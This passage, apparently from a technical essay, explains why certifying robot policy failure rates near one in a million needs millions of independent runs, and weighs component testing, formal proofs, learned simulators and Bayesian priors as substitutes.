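A policy whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 1% chance of passing this test, which requires 4.6 million runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 44 million. The runs must also be independent, and *Physical AI* notes that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated.

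A better proof can't greatly reduce the number of runs needed. A policy that fails once in a million runs will almost always complete 10,000 runs without failing, just as a policy that never fails would. To certify such a low failure rate from so few runs, the engineer has to assume something that the runs can't confirm.

### What can replace the missing runs?

One option is to test parts of the system separately. Suppose a robot hits someone only if both its planner and its emergency brake fail. Showing with 99.5% confidence that one of them fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 5,300 runs without a failure, so testing both takes about 10,600. Multiplying the two rates then gives a collision rate below one in a million with 99% confidence, but only if the failures are independent. If the sensors of both miss a glass door, for example, they could fail together as often as once in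 1,000 runs.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a controller will keep a robot within a safe region. Vincent and colleagues note that such methods usually place strict limits on how complex the policy and the model of the environment can be. The proof applies to the real robot only if that model is right.

A simulator can supply millions of runs, but the engineer has to trust it. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests a learned simulator that takes the first camera image and the robot's actions and predicts a video of the run. A language model then judges whether the predicted run succeeded. Across six policies with 90 sessions each, the predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983. This is good evidence that the simulator can rank policies, but 90 sessions per policy are far too few to show whether it predicts rare failures.

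Paired runs have the same problem. Suppose an engineer compares 4,600 real runs with simulations of the same environments, and the results agree every time. The engineer can then be 99% confident that the simulator is wrong in at most 0.1% of environments. Even if the policy never failed in a billion simulated runs, the limit on its real failure rate would still be 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 4.6 million real runs, as many as testing the policy without a simulator.

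Bayesian assumptions can reduce the number of runs much further. Cohen and colleagues' bound carries over the demonstrator's own record, so an event the demonstrator would never cause stays impossible for the imitator, but only while the true demonstrator is among the top models. An engineer could also put a prior directly on the failure rate. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance that the policy never fails and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100%. After $n$ runs without a failure, the posterior probability that the policy never fails is

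$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 98 clean runs, the engineer is 99% sure that the policy is perfect. But a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 91% chance of completing 98 runs without a failure, and the engineer would then be 99% sure that it never fails. The exact bound would require 4.6 million runs to certify even a failure rate of one in a million.
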